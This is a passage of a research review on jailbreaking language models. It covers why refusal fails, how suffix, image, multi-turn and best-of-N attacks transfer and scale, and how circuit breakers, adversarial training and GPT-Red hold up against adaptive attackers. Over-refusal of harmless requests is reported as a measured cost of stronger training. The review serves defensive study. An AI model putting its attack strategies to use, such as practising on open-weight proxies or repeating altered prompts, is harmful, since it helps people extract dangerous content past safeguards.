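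Yin and colleagues traced much of this drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information forward from earlier text. Switching these heads off brought the attack success rate in poorly aligned models below 10%. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or none of the original drop, so reasoning models don't have to lose their refusal this way.

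The decision to refuse or comply can also come early in a model's reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues picked requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its reasoning, and regenerated the reasoning from successive sentences. In a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one request, a first sentence led to compliance almost every time, while another with nearly the same meaning led to refusal in all 15 tries. In OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became clear more gradually. OpenAI had used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules, whereas the Llama model may have learned to write text that looks like deliberation without serving the same function. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison can't show which difference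 explains the result.

### Training several ways to refuse

If refusal fails because it depends on one signal, a developer could train the model to refuse using several. Coalson and Hong call this fail-closed alignment, after safety systems that keep blocking when one of their parts breaks. They trained the model in ten rounds. In each round, they found a direction whose removal disables refusal, blocked it along with all the directions from earlier rounds, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. The model then had to develop a way of refusing that used none of the blocked directions. They also trained it to keep answering harmless requests as it did before.

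They tested the method on five open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using six jailbreak methods and up to 200 harmful requests. Averaged over models and attacks, the attack success rate fell from 28.4% to 1.6%. Four other training methods reduced it to between 2.1% and 11.1%. The lead over the best of these was only 0.44 percentage points, just short of statistical significance. But the fail-closed models answered 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 77.6% for models trained with that method.

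Over-refusal still increased. The average share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the models answered fell from about 92% to 80%, and Llama 2 7B's share fell from 72% to 46%. The protection was also uneven, with one attack still succeeding on 21.5% of harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B.

There is good evidence that the method created real backups. In Llama 3 8B, erasing all ten directions found during training raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 0% to 1%. When the team trained a comparison version in which each round blocked only the newest direction, erasing its ten directions raised the share to 97%. In the fully trained model, the jailbreaks weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58%, and none suppressed all five. The other five were barely active on any prompt. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways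 that a search for directions can't detect.

The attacks in this test were weaker than those a determined attacker would use. Three of the six methods searched for prompts that worked on the defended model itself, but the main tests used standard versions of all six. None of these versions aims to defeat several refusal mechanisms at once. Many image defences survived standard attacks but failed when Tramèr and colleagues designed attacks specifically for them. The experiment shows that a model's refusal doesn't have to have a single point of failure, but not how long the backup mechanisms would hold against an attacker who knew about them.

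### Whether better training can fix this

Refusal seems to be concentrated in the first few tokens because of particular training methods. Qi and colleagues reduced this concentration only by adding unusual training examples. Dependence on a single direction also seems avoidable, given the backups in the fail-closed models and the results for the larger Qwen 3 models.

Other weaknesses are harder to attribute to a particular method. Training on behaviour rewards a model for what it writes during training, and very different internal mechanisms can produce the same answers. A model that refuses because of one fragile signal gets the same reward as a model with ten independent ones. To favour the sturdier model, the developer has to think of situations in which the fragile signal fails and create them during training, for example by starting answers with harmful text or blocking internal directions.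 More varied training can narrow the gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers, but it did not close the gap in any of these experiments.

The gap may not always be easy to exploit, since a model could generalise so well from its safety training that the remaining failures take enormous effort to find. Wei and colleagues suggest that fully resolving the conflict between objectives may mean teaching human values from pretraining onwards instead of adding them at the end. Even then, if the model still had the dangerous knowledge, someone could retrain it to stop refusing.

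### Whether the model ever learned the rule

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an essay on an online forum, argues from jailbreaks that models never learned the rule their developers intended. According to the essay, "Don't help people cause serious harm" is a simple rule that appears throughout the training data, nobody rewarded models for giving out nerve agent recipes, and companies have strong incentives to stop jailbreaks. Yet a change of language or format can still defeat refusal, although the model apparently recognises the harm. The essay concludes that models learned narrow substitutes that match the rule only on the kinds of prompts used in training. It calls this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended goal elsewhere.

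One reader objected that jailbreaks show that alignment is imperfect, not absent. Another argued that a language model can play many characters, like the good and bad authors in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, and that some jailbreaks replace the well-behaved assistant with a different character. On this view, the assistant still has good values but is no longer the one answering. The essay's author responded that users need the whole model to be safe, and it isn't if a prompt can so easily replace the assistant.

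The same reader also pointed out that many jailbreaks rely on a false story in which helping would be right. A decent person might fall for such a story too, and we would call them gullible rather than wicked. Another participant answered that gullibility can't explain jailbreaks made of apparent gibberish, which don't persuade the model of anything.

Measurements of models' internal signals give mixed evidence on whether jailbroken models recognise harm. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks reduced the harmfulness signal in most of the models it tested, as one would expect if the models failed to notice the harm. The reduction was large in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. Chua and colleagues found that the signal survived a role-playing attack and came back while the model was writing, which fits the essay's claim that models recognise the harm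 and answer anyway. But a signal that tracks harmful content doesn't show that the model understands the content is wrong, since a model might need to represent what a text is about in order to write it.

The claim about narrow substitutes has the stronger support. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Claude v1.3 resisted every role-playing attack, but it also refused a harmless request in the same format and remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack. It seems to have learned to refuse based on a prompt's style rather than the harm in the request. This suggests a misgeneralised rule, but doesn't establish that the model has a goal of its own. Image classifiers also rely on clues that fail under attack, and their errors can be explained without attributing goals to them.

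The right remedy depends on whether the model recognizes the harm. If it doesn't, it needs safety training on more kinds of prompt, or a way to check the user's claims. If it does but complies anyway, it needs a stronger connection between recognition and refusal, which *HARC* tries to build through training.

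## Experiments on why jailbreaks carry over from one model to another

Most experiments on the inner workings of refusal use open-weight models. A jailbreak found on one of these models is much more dangerous if it also works on a commercial chatbot. A jailbreak transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was found on.

When jailbreaks carry over from one model to another, attackers can practise on a downloaded model and fail many times without anyone noticing. They can then try a few well-tested prompts on the guarded chatbot, and may succeed before the company behind it has seen enough suspicious attempts to close the account. The practice is only worthwhile if the guarded model can do something the downloaded one can't, since otherwise the attacker could just use the downloaded model's answers.

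### Nonsense text that worked on commercial chatbots

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an automated search could produce jailbreaks that transfer between models. The search looked for a suffix, a short and mostly meaningless string of text, that made a model likely to start its answer by agreeing when added to a harmful request. The search needs the model's parameters, so the team ran it on two open-weight chatbots, Vicuna and Guanaco. The only remaining step was to paste the result into public chatbots, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, a set of slides about the work by Wang, Zou and colleagues.

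The table shows the share of 388 harmful requests that each commercial model made a reasonable attempt to answer.

| Model | Request alone | Best suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
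| PaLM 2 | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The results surprised many researchers because the team had never optimised a suffix on any of these models. But transfer was erratic. Adding Guanaco as a second practice model made the suffix far more effective against Claude 1 but slightly less effective against GPT-4. Longer searches sometimes made a suffix transfer less well because it became too closely fitted to the practice models.

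Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 did so badly because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which made Vicuna a rough copy of that model. If so, the attacks' low success rate on Claude 2 might be partly due to the lack of a similar copy of Claude, and not only to better safety training.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The team warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and all five models are several generations old. Companies patch exact prompts once those prompts circulate widely, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026).

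### Attacks that did not carry over

Meade, Patel and Reddy disputed that such attacks are universal in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), where "trigger" is another word for a suffix of this kind. Angell, Brinkmann and He cite the paper in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025) as evidence that attacks transfer inconsistently, especially to models with heavy safety training or training on human preferences.

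Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, had even less success with images. They studied more than 40 open-weight models that accept both images and text. For each attack, they adjusted an image's pixels until a model answered harmful requests that accompanied the image. This always worked on the attacked model, usually within 500 steps. The same image had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a language model or image-processing component with the attacked model.

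They then optimised single images against eight models at once. Each image jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group. Attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one.

Attacks carried over only between near-copies of a model. When two models started from identical parameters and one was trained on extra data, an image made for one raised the other's score for harmful, useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image made for a model that had gone through its training data once scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, when the model scored 30% without any attack. An image made to attack eight near-copies of a target together worked almost perfectly on the target, except when the target had gone through a different sequence of training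 stages.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may give the search too much freedom. There are roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes of the length Zou and colleagues used, but about 10¹·⁹ ᵐⁱˡˡⁱᵒⁿ possible colour images of 512 by 512 pixels. With so many options, a search can find an image that exploits quirks of the eight models it was run on, rather than a weakness that other models share. This would explain why eight models were no harder to attack than one, but it remains a conjecture. It also doesn't explain why altered pictures often fool several image classifiers, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. Schaeffer and colleagues tried hard to find transferable image jailbreaks and mostly failed, but they don't claim that such jailbreaks are impossible.

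### Similar models share weaknesses

Angell and colleagues looked for a general rule that predicts when text jailbreaks transfer. They applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They ran each prompt ten times on each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. They defined a prompt's strength on a model as its average score over the ten answers, and counted the prompt as successful if at least one answer scored 0.5 or higher.

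To compare two models' internal representations, the team used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, which gave a set of neighbouring pairs for each model. The similarity of two models with sets G and G′ is

|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

the number of pairs that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one. If the models agree on half of each prompt's neighbours, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Harmless prompts shouldn't trigger refusal, so the measure mostly reflects how the models represent ordinary text.

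For each pair of models, the team then calculated how well a prompt's strength on the first model predicted its success on the second. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the second model had been stronger on the first than a randomly chosen prompt that failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. No pair of highly similar models scored low, though some dissimilar pairs scored high. Similarity and score were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

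This correlation may not mean that similarity causes transfer, since models from the same family often share training data and methods, which could produce both. Also, a high score means only that the prompts that work on the second model tend to be those that were strong on the first. The second model might still refuse most of the prompts.

The team's next experiment is more informative because it changed how similar the models were. Zou and colleagues had proposed training models to imitate other chatbots, using those chatbots' answers, and checking whether attacks then transferred better. Angell and colleagues did this with three pairs of open-weight models from different families. In each pair, they trained a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with the student's own refusals of harmful ones. The student never saw how the teacher responded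 to a harmful request.

Similarity rose most between a Qwen student and its Gemma teacher, from 0.28 to 0.42, and their agreement on neighbours rose from about 44% to 59%. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, prompts that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher than before, both among the existing 10,329 prompts and among new attacks that the team optimised on the student.

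Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in models' representations that stronger refusal training can't fix, and they recommend separate classifiers. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because training on another model's answers can change more than the similarity score, and transfer didn't rise in step with similarity. They also never strengthened a teacher model's refusal to see whether fewer attacks would carry over. But they do show that keeping a model's parameters secret may not prevent others from building a useful model to practice attacks on, because the secret model's harmless answers reveal a good deal about it.

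### How models come to resemble each other

Developers train different chatbots on much of the same public text, which is one reason to expect common weaknesses. Angell and colleagues also cite the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that models converge on similar representations even when their data and training objectives differ. Two models could then share the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described, and the same unusual prompt format could defeat both.

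Training a model on another model's answers makes the two more similar. Small models are often trained to imitate larger ones, and in Angell and colleagues' control experiments, training a model to further imitate another from the same family hardly changed their similarity. They suggest that such models may already be about as similar as they can get.

Many companies also build products by fine-tuning a public model, which attackers can download too. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested how much the public model reveals about which jailbreaks will work on its derivatives. For models derived from Llama 2 7B chat, a simple classifier that used only the original model's internal signals predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would work on an unseen derivative. Many of a public model's weaknesses therefore remain recognisable after fine-tuning.

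Similarity between models probably doesn't fully explain why jailbreaks transfer. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found three statistical properties that correlate strongly with whether suffixes transfer. One is a property of the harmful request without a suffix, so some requests may be easier to jailbreak on any model.

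### A prompt that outlived the model it was made for

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports an extreme case of transfer between related models. The researchers, from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, on subjects including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The unchanged jailbreak succeeded on every request and took about 15 minutes of work. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

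The image attacks of Schaeffer and colleagues weakened after a little more training, but this prompt still worked on a new version of the model. It relied on a pretext rather than finely adjusted pixels, which may be why changes in the parameters affected it less. Struppek and colleagues infer that any updates to the model's safeguards had failed to address a publicly known weakness. They ran the test on DeepSeek's hosted service, where the company could still block the prompt, but it can't block it on copies that people have already downloaded.

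Successive models from one developer are likely to have a lot in common, so the result doesn't show that prompts usually work across different companies' models. Some weaknesses also disappear when a model is updated. Timm and colleagues, also at FAR.AI, ran the same set of attacks on two versions of Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI. Ten of the attacks got Grok 4.3 to comply with a wide range of biological requests, but none did the same with Grok 4.5. In the other four subject areas, the newer version had about as many weaknesses as the older one, or more.

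### Reusing a prompt and reusing an idea

An attacker can copy a jailbreak word for word or write a new one based on the same idea. Timm and colleagues compared flagship models from four companies in the summer of 2026, using 67 techniques collected mostly from public sources. They usually rewrote the techniques because they expected companies to have patched the published wording. In their view, "what transfers is the underlying mechanism".

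An experienced attacker then combined these techniques into 500 jailbreaks without tailoring them to any particular model. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subject areas. Of the 500, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 were universal on both, though not necessarily in the same subject area. None was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

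Old ideas in new wording can thus defeat current models from two unrelated companies. The overlap also suggests that the same exact prompt can work on different companies' models if it is too new for anyone to have patched. But only some techniques helped consistently on both Grok and Gemini, while others helped only in some subject areas. Timm and colleagues tested complete commercial services, so classifiers as well as refusal training may explain why two models resisted. They also did not test attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which tend to work better on the strongest targets.

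An attacker who fails to jailbreak one model can also switch to a weaker one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, reports that the cost of a jailbreak varies more than a hundredfold across the four models.

There is less recent evidence for direct transfer from small open-weight models to the most advanced commercial ones. In September 2026, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* interviewed Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also runs the AI security company Gray Swan AI. The episode's description mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", but names no models and gives no figures. Fredrikson co-wrote the 2023 suffix study, so the quote may refer to that work.

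There is therefore better evidence that jailbreak ideas transfer to current commercial models than that exact prompts do. Exact prompts transfer well between closely related models, such as successive versions of a model or a student and its teacher, but unpredictably between unrelated ones, and a company can block them once it knows the wording. None of these studies tested both the original prompts and adapted versions on the same models, so it isn't clear how much of the success of adapted attacks comes from the idea and how much from the skill of the person adapting it. To be robust, refusal training has to make a model refuse new versions of a known jailbreak as well as those in its training examples.

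## Tests of stronger training against attackers who adapt

Developers have tried several ways to make models refuse harmful requests even when the jailbreak is unlike those in the training examples. Most of these methods did very well in their first tests, but those tests usually used existing attacks that nobody had adapted to the new defence.

### Training on attacks and on internal states

The most direct method is adversarial training, borrowed from work on image models. A program searches for jailbreaks while the model is training, and the model learns to refuse the ones it finds. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the open-weight model Mistral 7B that other researchers had trained against one type of automated search. That search succeeded on 88.7% of harmful requests to an ordinary Mistral and 7.8% of requests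 to the adversarially trained version. Two other automated attacks still succeeded on 68.7% and 59.9% of requests to the adversarially trained version.

In latent adversarial training, a program adjusts the numbers that represent the text inside the model until the model begins to comply, and the model then learns to refuse despite those changes. This avoids a slow search through individual words and can prepare the model for internal states that no known prompt produces.

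Zou and colleagues proposed a different method, circuit breakers, which disrupts harmful answers instead of teaching refusals. (Zou also led the 2023 study of transferable suffixes.) Let r be the original model's internal representation of a piece of text and r′ the retrained model's representation of the same text. On harmful answers, training minimises

max(0, cos(r, r′)),

where the cosine is 1 if the two representations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Once they are at right angles, the model has lost its thread and usually produces nonsense. On harmless text, training minimises the distance between r and r′, so that the model keeps working as before. Training begins with all its weight on disruption and ends with equal weight on disruption and preservation. The reasoning behind the method is that attackers can write endless prompts, but every successful one must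 lead the model into representing a harmful answer.

In the first tests, the average success rate across nine attacks and plain requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. The average was 0.8% on Cygnet, a commercial version with additional safeguards. One attack adjusted the model's input numbers directly, and Zou and colleagues used it as a stand-in for a worst-case attacker.

A month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to that attack and raised its success rate against the circuit-breaker models to 100%. The attack uses inputs that no one can type, and Schwinn acknowledges that the result might not carry over to ordinary prompts. But the result showed that the original test was far from the worst case.

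### People in long conversations

Experienced testers soon found that ordinary prompts worked too. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired people, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. The testers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window, with no access to the models' internals. The defences were circuit breakers, Cygnet, latent adversarial training and a method that trains refusal throughout the answer, much like the deeper refusal training of Qi and colleagues.

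A tester had 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests. If the tester only partly succeeded, a second person started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the answer. The testers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests to Cygnet, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for every attack that used actual prompts. Against the other three defences, the testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. A successful jailbreak took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

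About 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one message. Most automated attacks at the time used a single message, and much of the training against them targeted single-message attacks. Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than plain circuit breakers did, but people broke it more often, so automated tests ranked the two defences wrongly.

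Li and colleagues warn against treating the gap as a pure comparison of people and programs, because only the people could hold conversations with the model. All four defences also protected the same small model, without the classifiers that usually guard a commercial service. But a real attacker usually wants answers to a few requests, not 240, and can spend far more than half an hour on each.

### Twelve defences tested again

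In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the broadest retest so far. They took twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and chose for each the attack they thought most likely to work. Only two of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, while the rest were meant to stop prompt injection by outsiders.

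Each automated attack was a loop in which a program proposed attack text, scored the defended model's response and revised the most promising versions. In one type of attack, the program was a language model that had the description of the defence from its published paper and learned from its successes. The team also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

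The table covers the six defences that rely on training or added instructions. An empty cell means the team gave no figure of its own for fixed attacks.

| Defence | Meant to stop | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers (training) | Jailbreaks | | 100% |
| RPO (optimised instructions) | Jailbreaks | | 96–98% |
| StruQ (training) | Prompt injection | | 100% |
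| MetaSecAlign (training) | Prompt injection | 2% | 96% |
| Spotlighting (instructions) | Prompt injection | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching (instructions) | Prompt injection | as low as 1% | over 95% |

The other six defences try to detect attacks, and adaptive attackers got past most of them about as often.

These figures show that the defences don't hold, but Nasr and colleagues deliberately left aside how much effort it takes to break them. Their appendix gives some indication. An automated search succeeded in every scenario against an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters, typically after 14 queries. Against MetaSecAlign, which is the same model with extra training, the search succeeded in 96% of scenarios, typically after 37 queries. The extra training therefore less than tripled the number of queries an attacker typically needed, although the test with fixed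 attacks had suggested almost complete protection.

The underlying model mattered more than the added defence. With Spotlighting in place, 43.7% of the contestants' submissions succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 1% against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The automated search also succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini, but it still succeeded in 75% of scenarios without any defence and 47% with Spotlighting. The fixed attacks had never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, so a company that relied on them would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

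People also did better than programs in this contest. Of the 29 prompt-injection scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69% within 800 queries. The comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

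A fixed test also measures a model in only one setting. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared jailbreaks for seven small open-weight models and then changed only the model's standing instructions, giving it a personality such as conscientious or outgoing. The success rate of one attack on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%, while that of another on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%. No personality was consistently safer than the others. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every harmful request under all the instructions tested. Companies that build products on a model often write such instructions, so the developer's own test may not show how well those products resist attacks.

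### More reasoning before the answer

OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about written safety rules, which gives it a chance to recognise a jailbreak before it answers. OpenAI reported that the method reduced both successful jailbreaks and over-refusal. In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Wojciech Zaremba reported that many attacks succeeded less often when a reasoning model had longer to think, though there were exceptions.

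The contest run by Nasr and colleagues is a rough test of whether extra thinking protects a model from human attackers. In five scenarios, people attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without its thinking mode, and with no added defence. With thinking on, the share of successful submissions was lower in two scenarios (in one, 10.7% instead of 28.8%) and higher in the other three (in one, 12.8% instead of 2.9%). These figures don't refute OpenAI's findings about jailbreaks, because the attacks were prompt injections and contestants could put more effort into one version than the other. But they provide no evidence that extra thinking reliably protects a model from people who adapt.

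Reasoning also can't make up for narrow training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic reward their models for resisting attacks written by people, generated by other models or seen in real use. These sets of attacks are small, and a model can quickly learn to resist those particular attacks and still be vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

### An attacker that trains alongside the model

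GPT-Red is OpenAI's attempt to solve this problem with an attacker that keeps improving. Nasr and colleagues noted that adversarial training produced lasting robustness in image classifiers only when the program searched for new attacks throughout training. GPT-Red uses this approach for language models, through self-play.

In each round, the system picks a task for a defending model, such as finding a document, and a place where an outsider could plant text, such as a search result. GPT-Red gets a goal, such as stealing a password. It tests drafts on the defender, reads the responses and submits one attack. If the attack breaks the rules of the scenario, GPT-Red gets no reward. Otherwise the defender continues its task with the planted text in view. GPT-Red gets a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender gets one if it resists and finishes the task. Reinforcement learning then updates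 both models.

GPT-Red tended to settle on one narrow style of attack when it trained against a single defender, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. The training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues say this makes it the largest documented safety training run.

The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that in a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people still did better than programs. Part of the change comes from letting the program practice on the target. Without GPT-Red's training, GPT-5.5 did about as well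 as the people when it could submit only one attack, and much better when it could try out drafts. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. How robust that model appears depends heavily on the test:

- It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts to override its instructions from the user's side of the conversation.
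- In the copied contest, where attacks arrive in outside content, GPT-Red's success rate was below 4%.
- On attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, including the strongest half of the attacks it had collected, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89%.
- It resisted all the attacks that people had written for the original contest, but those people had been attacking older models, so this was a fixed test of the kind that misled earlier researchers.

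These are large gains against an attacker that adapts, and better evidence than any of the twelve earlier defences had. They are much weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because nearly all the published results concern prompt injection. GPT-Red also had less training on harmful requests and on conversations with several turns, where Li and colleagues found people so effective. Prompt injection has two advantages for self-play that jailbreaks lack. The attacker can change only one document or message, much as an image attacker can change each pixel only slightly, and a program can often check whether the attack worked, for example by looking for a leaked password. GPT-Red may eventually improve refusal as much, but nobody has shown that yet.

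### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

Even if the model failed only 0.05% of the time, an attacker making independent attempts would have an even chance of at least one success after about 1,400 tries. How the chance of success actually grows with more tries depends on how the model's failures are spread across requests, and researchers have measured this by making many attempts.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested models that are now old by sending them up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each of 159 harmful requests. Making the alterations took no skill, and the program did not use failed attempts to choose later ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words, 41% after 100 altered copies, and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% after 100 copies, at a cost of about $9 for the whole set. The circuit-breaker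 version of Llama 3 8B, which had done very well in its first tests, reached 52% after 10,000 copies.

The share of requests answered after N tries, S, roughly followed the formula

−log S = aN⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants that differ between models. This is a power law, in which multiplying the tries by a fixed number always divides −log S by a fixed number. Drawing the curve through the two Claude figures gives an a of about 3.2 and a b of about 0.28. The table compares it with what would happen if every request were equally hard.

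| Tries per request | Power law | All requests equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 78% | almost 100% |
| 100,000 | 88% | almost 100% |

The attacker's success rate rises slowly with more tries because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain, but it has no obvious ceiling. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 tries to within 4.4 percentage points on average, though the predictions tended to be too low for the models that failed most.

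Chance explains much of this. When Hughes and colleagues re-sent a prompt that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time. Altering the prompt also helped, producing several times as many successes at 500 tries as repeating it unchanged.

In September 2026, *Escaping Alignment* offered a physical explanation and disputed the power law. It compares a harmful answer to a particle escaping from a trap. The chance that one try succeeds is

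p = e^(−α − η/T),

or 1 if that expression is larger. Here α is a fixed barrier that depends on the request, η is a further barrier that changes at random with each altered copy, and T is the temperature, a setting for how randomly the model picks its words. Some requests have much higher barriers than others, and averaging over them produces a curve that looks like a power law over a short range but keeps getting steeper.

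The barrier model, which has five constants for each language model, was fitted to results from the first 100 copies. It predicted the share of requests still unanswered at up to 10,000 copies to within a factor of about 1.2. A power law fitted to the same data was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20. The test covered only small open-weight models, mostly with an attack that alters the numbers fed into the model rather than the words of the request. If the result holds more widely, developers who extend a power law from a short test will underestimate how many requests a patient attacker can get answered.

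The barrier model also gives developers some good news, because raising the barrier sharply increases the number of tries an attacker needs. If the average chance of success per try is e⁻ᴱ, where E is the barrier, an attacker needs roughly eᴱ tries, which is about 1,100 when E is 7 and 1.2 million when E is 14. An attacker who relies on blind repetition must therefore try a million times as often when success becomes a million times rarer. This is a much larger burden than in the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, where making bad behaviour a million times rarer lengthens the attacker's prompt by only a few sentences.

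Few determined attackers would rely on blind repetition alone, though. Hughes and colleagues combined it with another known jailbreak and cut the tries needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274. Forecasts are also less reliable for combined attacks. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, such an attack worked on nearly every try for some requests but only rarely for many others, and a standard forecasting method could not fit this pattern.

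Very long tests can also exaggerate the danger. If a judge wrongly marks one refusal in a thousand as harmful, 10,000 tries at a request will produce about ten false successes. A human check in *Escaping Alignment* found that only 14% of the answers flagged by one automated judge were really harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. With stricter judging, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded. Hughes and colleagues reviewed their successes by hand, but counted an answer as a success if it gave any relevant information, even if incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same requests repeatedly, without altering them. Their automated judge counted half of the requests as successful, but after reading the answers they put the true share at 42%.

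A model that rarely fails on a single request can therefore still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Even if 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 3.6% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate just over half of attackers would succeed within 20 attempts.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

Stronger training often makes a model less useful. The adversarially trained Mistral scored 6.0 out of 10 on a standard test of conversation, compared with 7.6 for the ordinary version. Circuit breakers hardly changed that score, and Zou and colleagues described their method as preserving usefulness. In their own test on real users' conversations, however, refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 8B. At the Llama rates, a service with a million harmless requests a day would refuse 40,000 more of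 them, and experienced testers could still defeat the defence in a quarter of an hour. Coalson and Hong's fail-closed models lost more usefulness, especially on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

OpenAI says that training with GPT-Red did not affect GPT-5.6's normal abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests, but the announcement gives no figures. The claim is plausible for prompt injection, because the right response to a planted instruction is to ignore it and finish the user's task, so a model that refused the task would lose its reward. With jailbreaks, refusal is often the right response, and training that rewards it too freely can easily make the model refuse harmless requests that look similar.

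### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All these methods try to stop a model from revealing knowledge it still has. Some developers have instead tried to remove it after pretraining, which is called machine unlearning, but the knowledge can survive. Li and colleagues' testers spent 240 hours in total trying to get answers to 43 questions from a model that had "unlearned" hazardous biology. Their success rate was 26 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. This task was harder than their other work, perhaps because none of them was a biosecurity expert.

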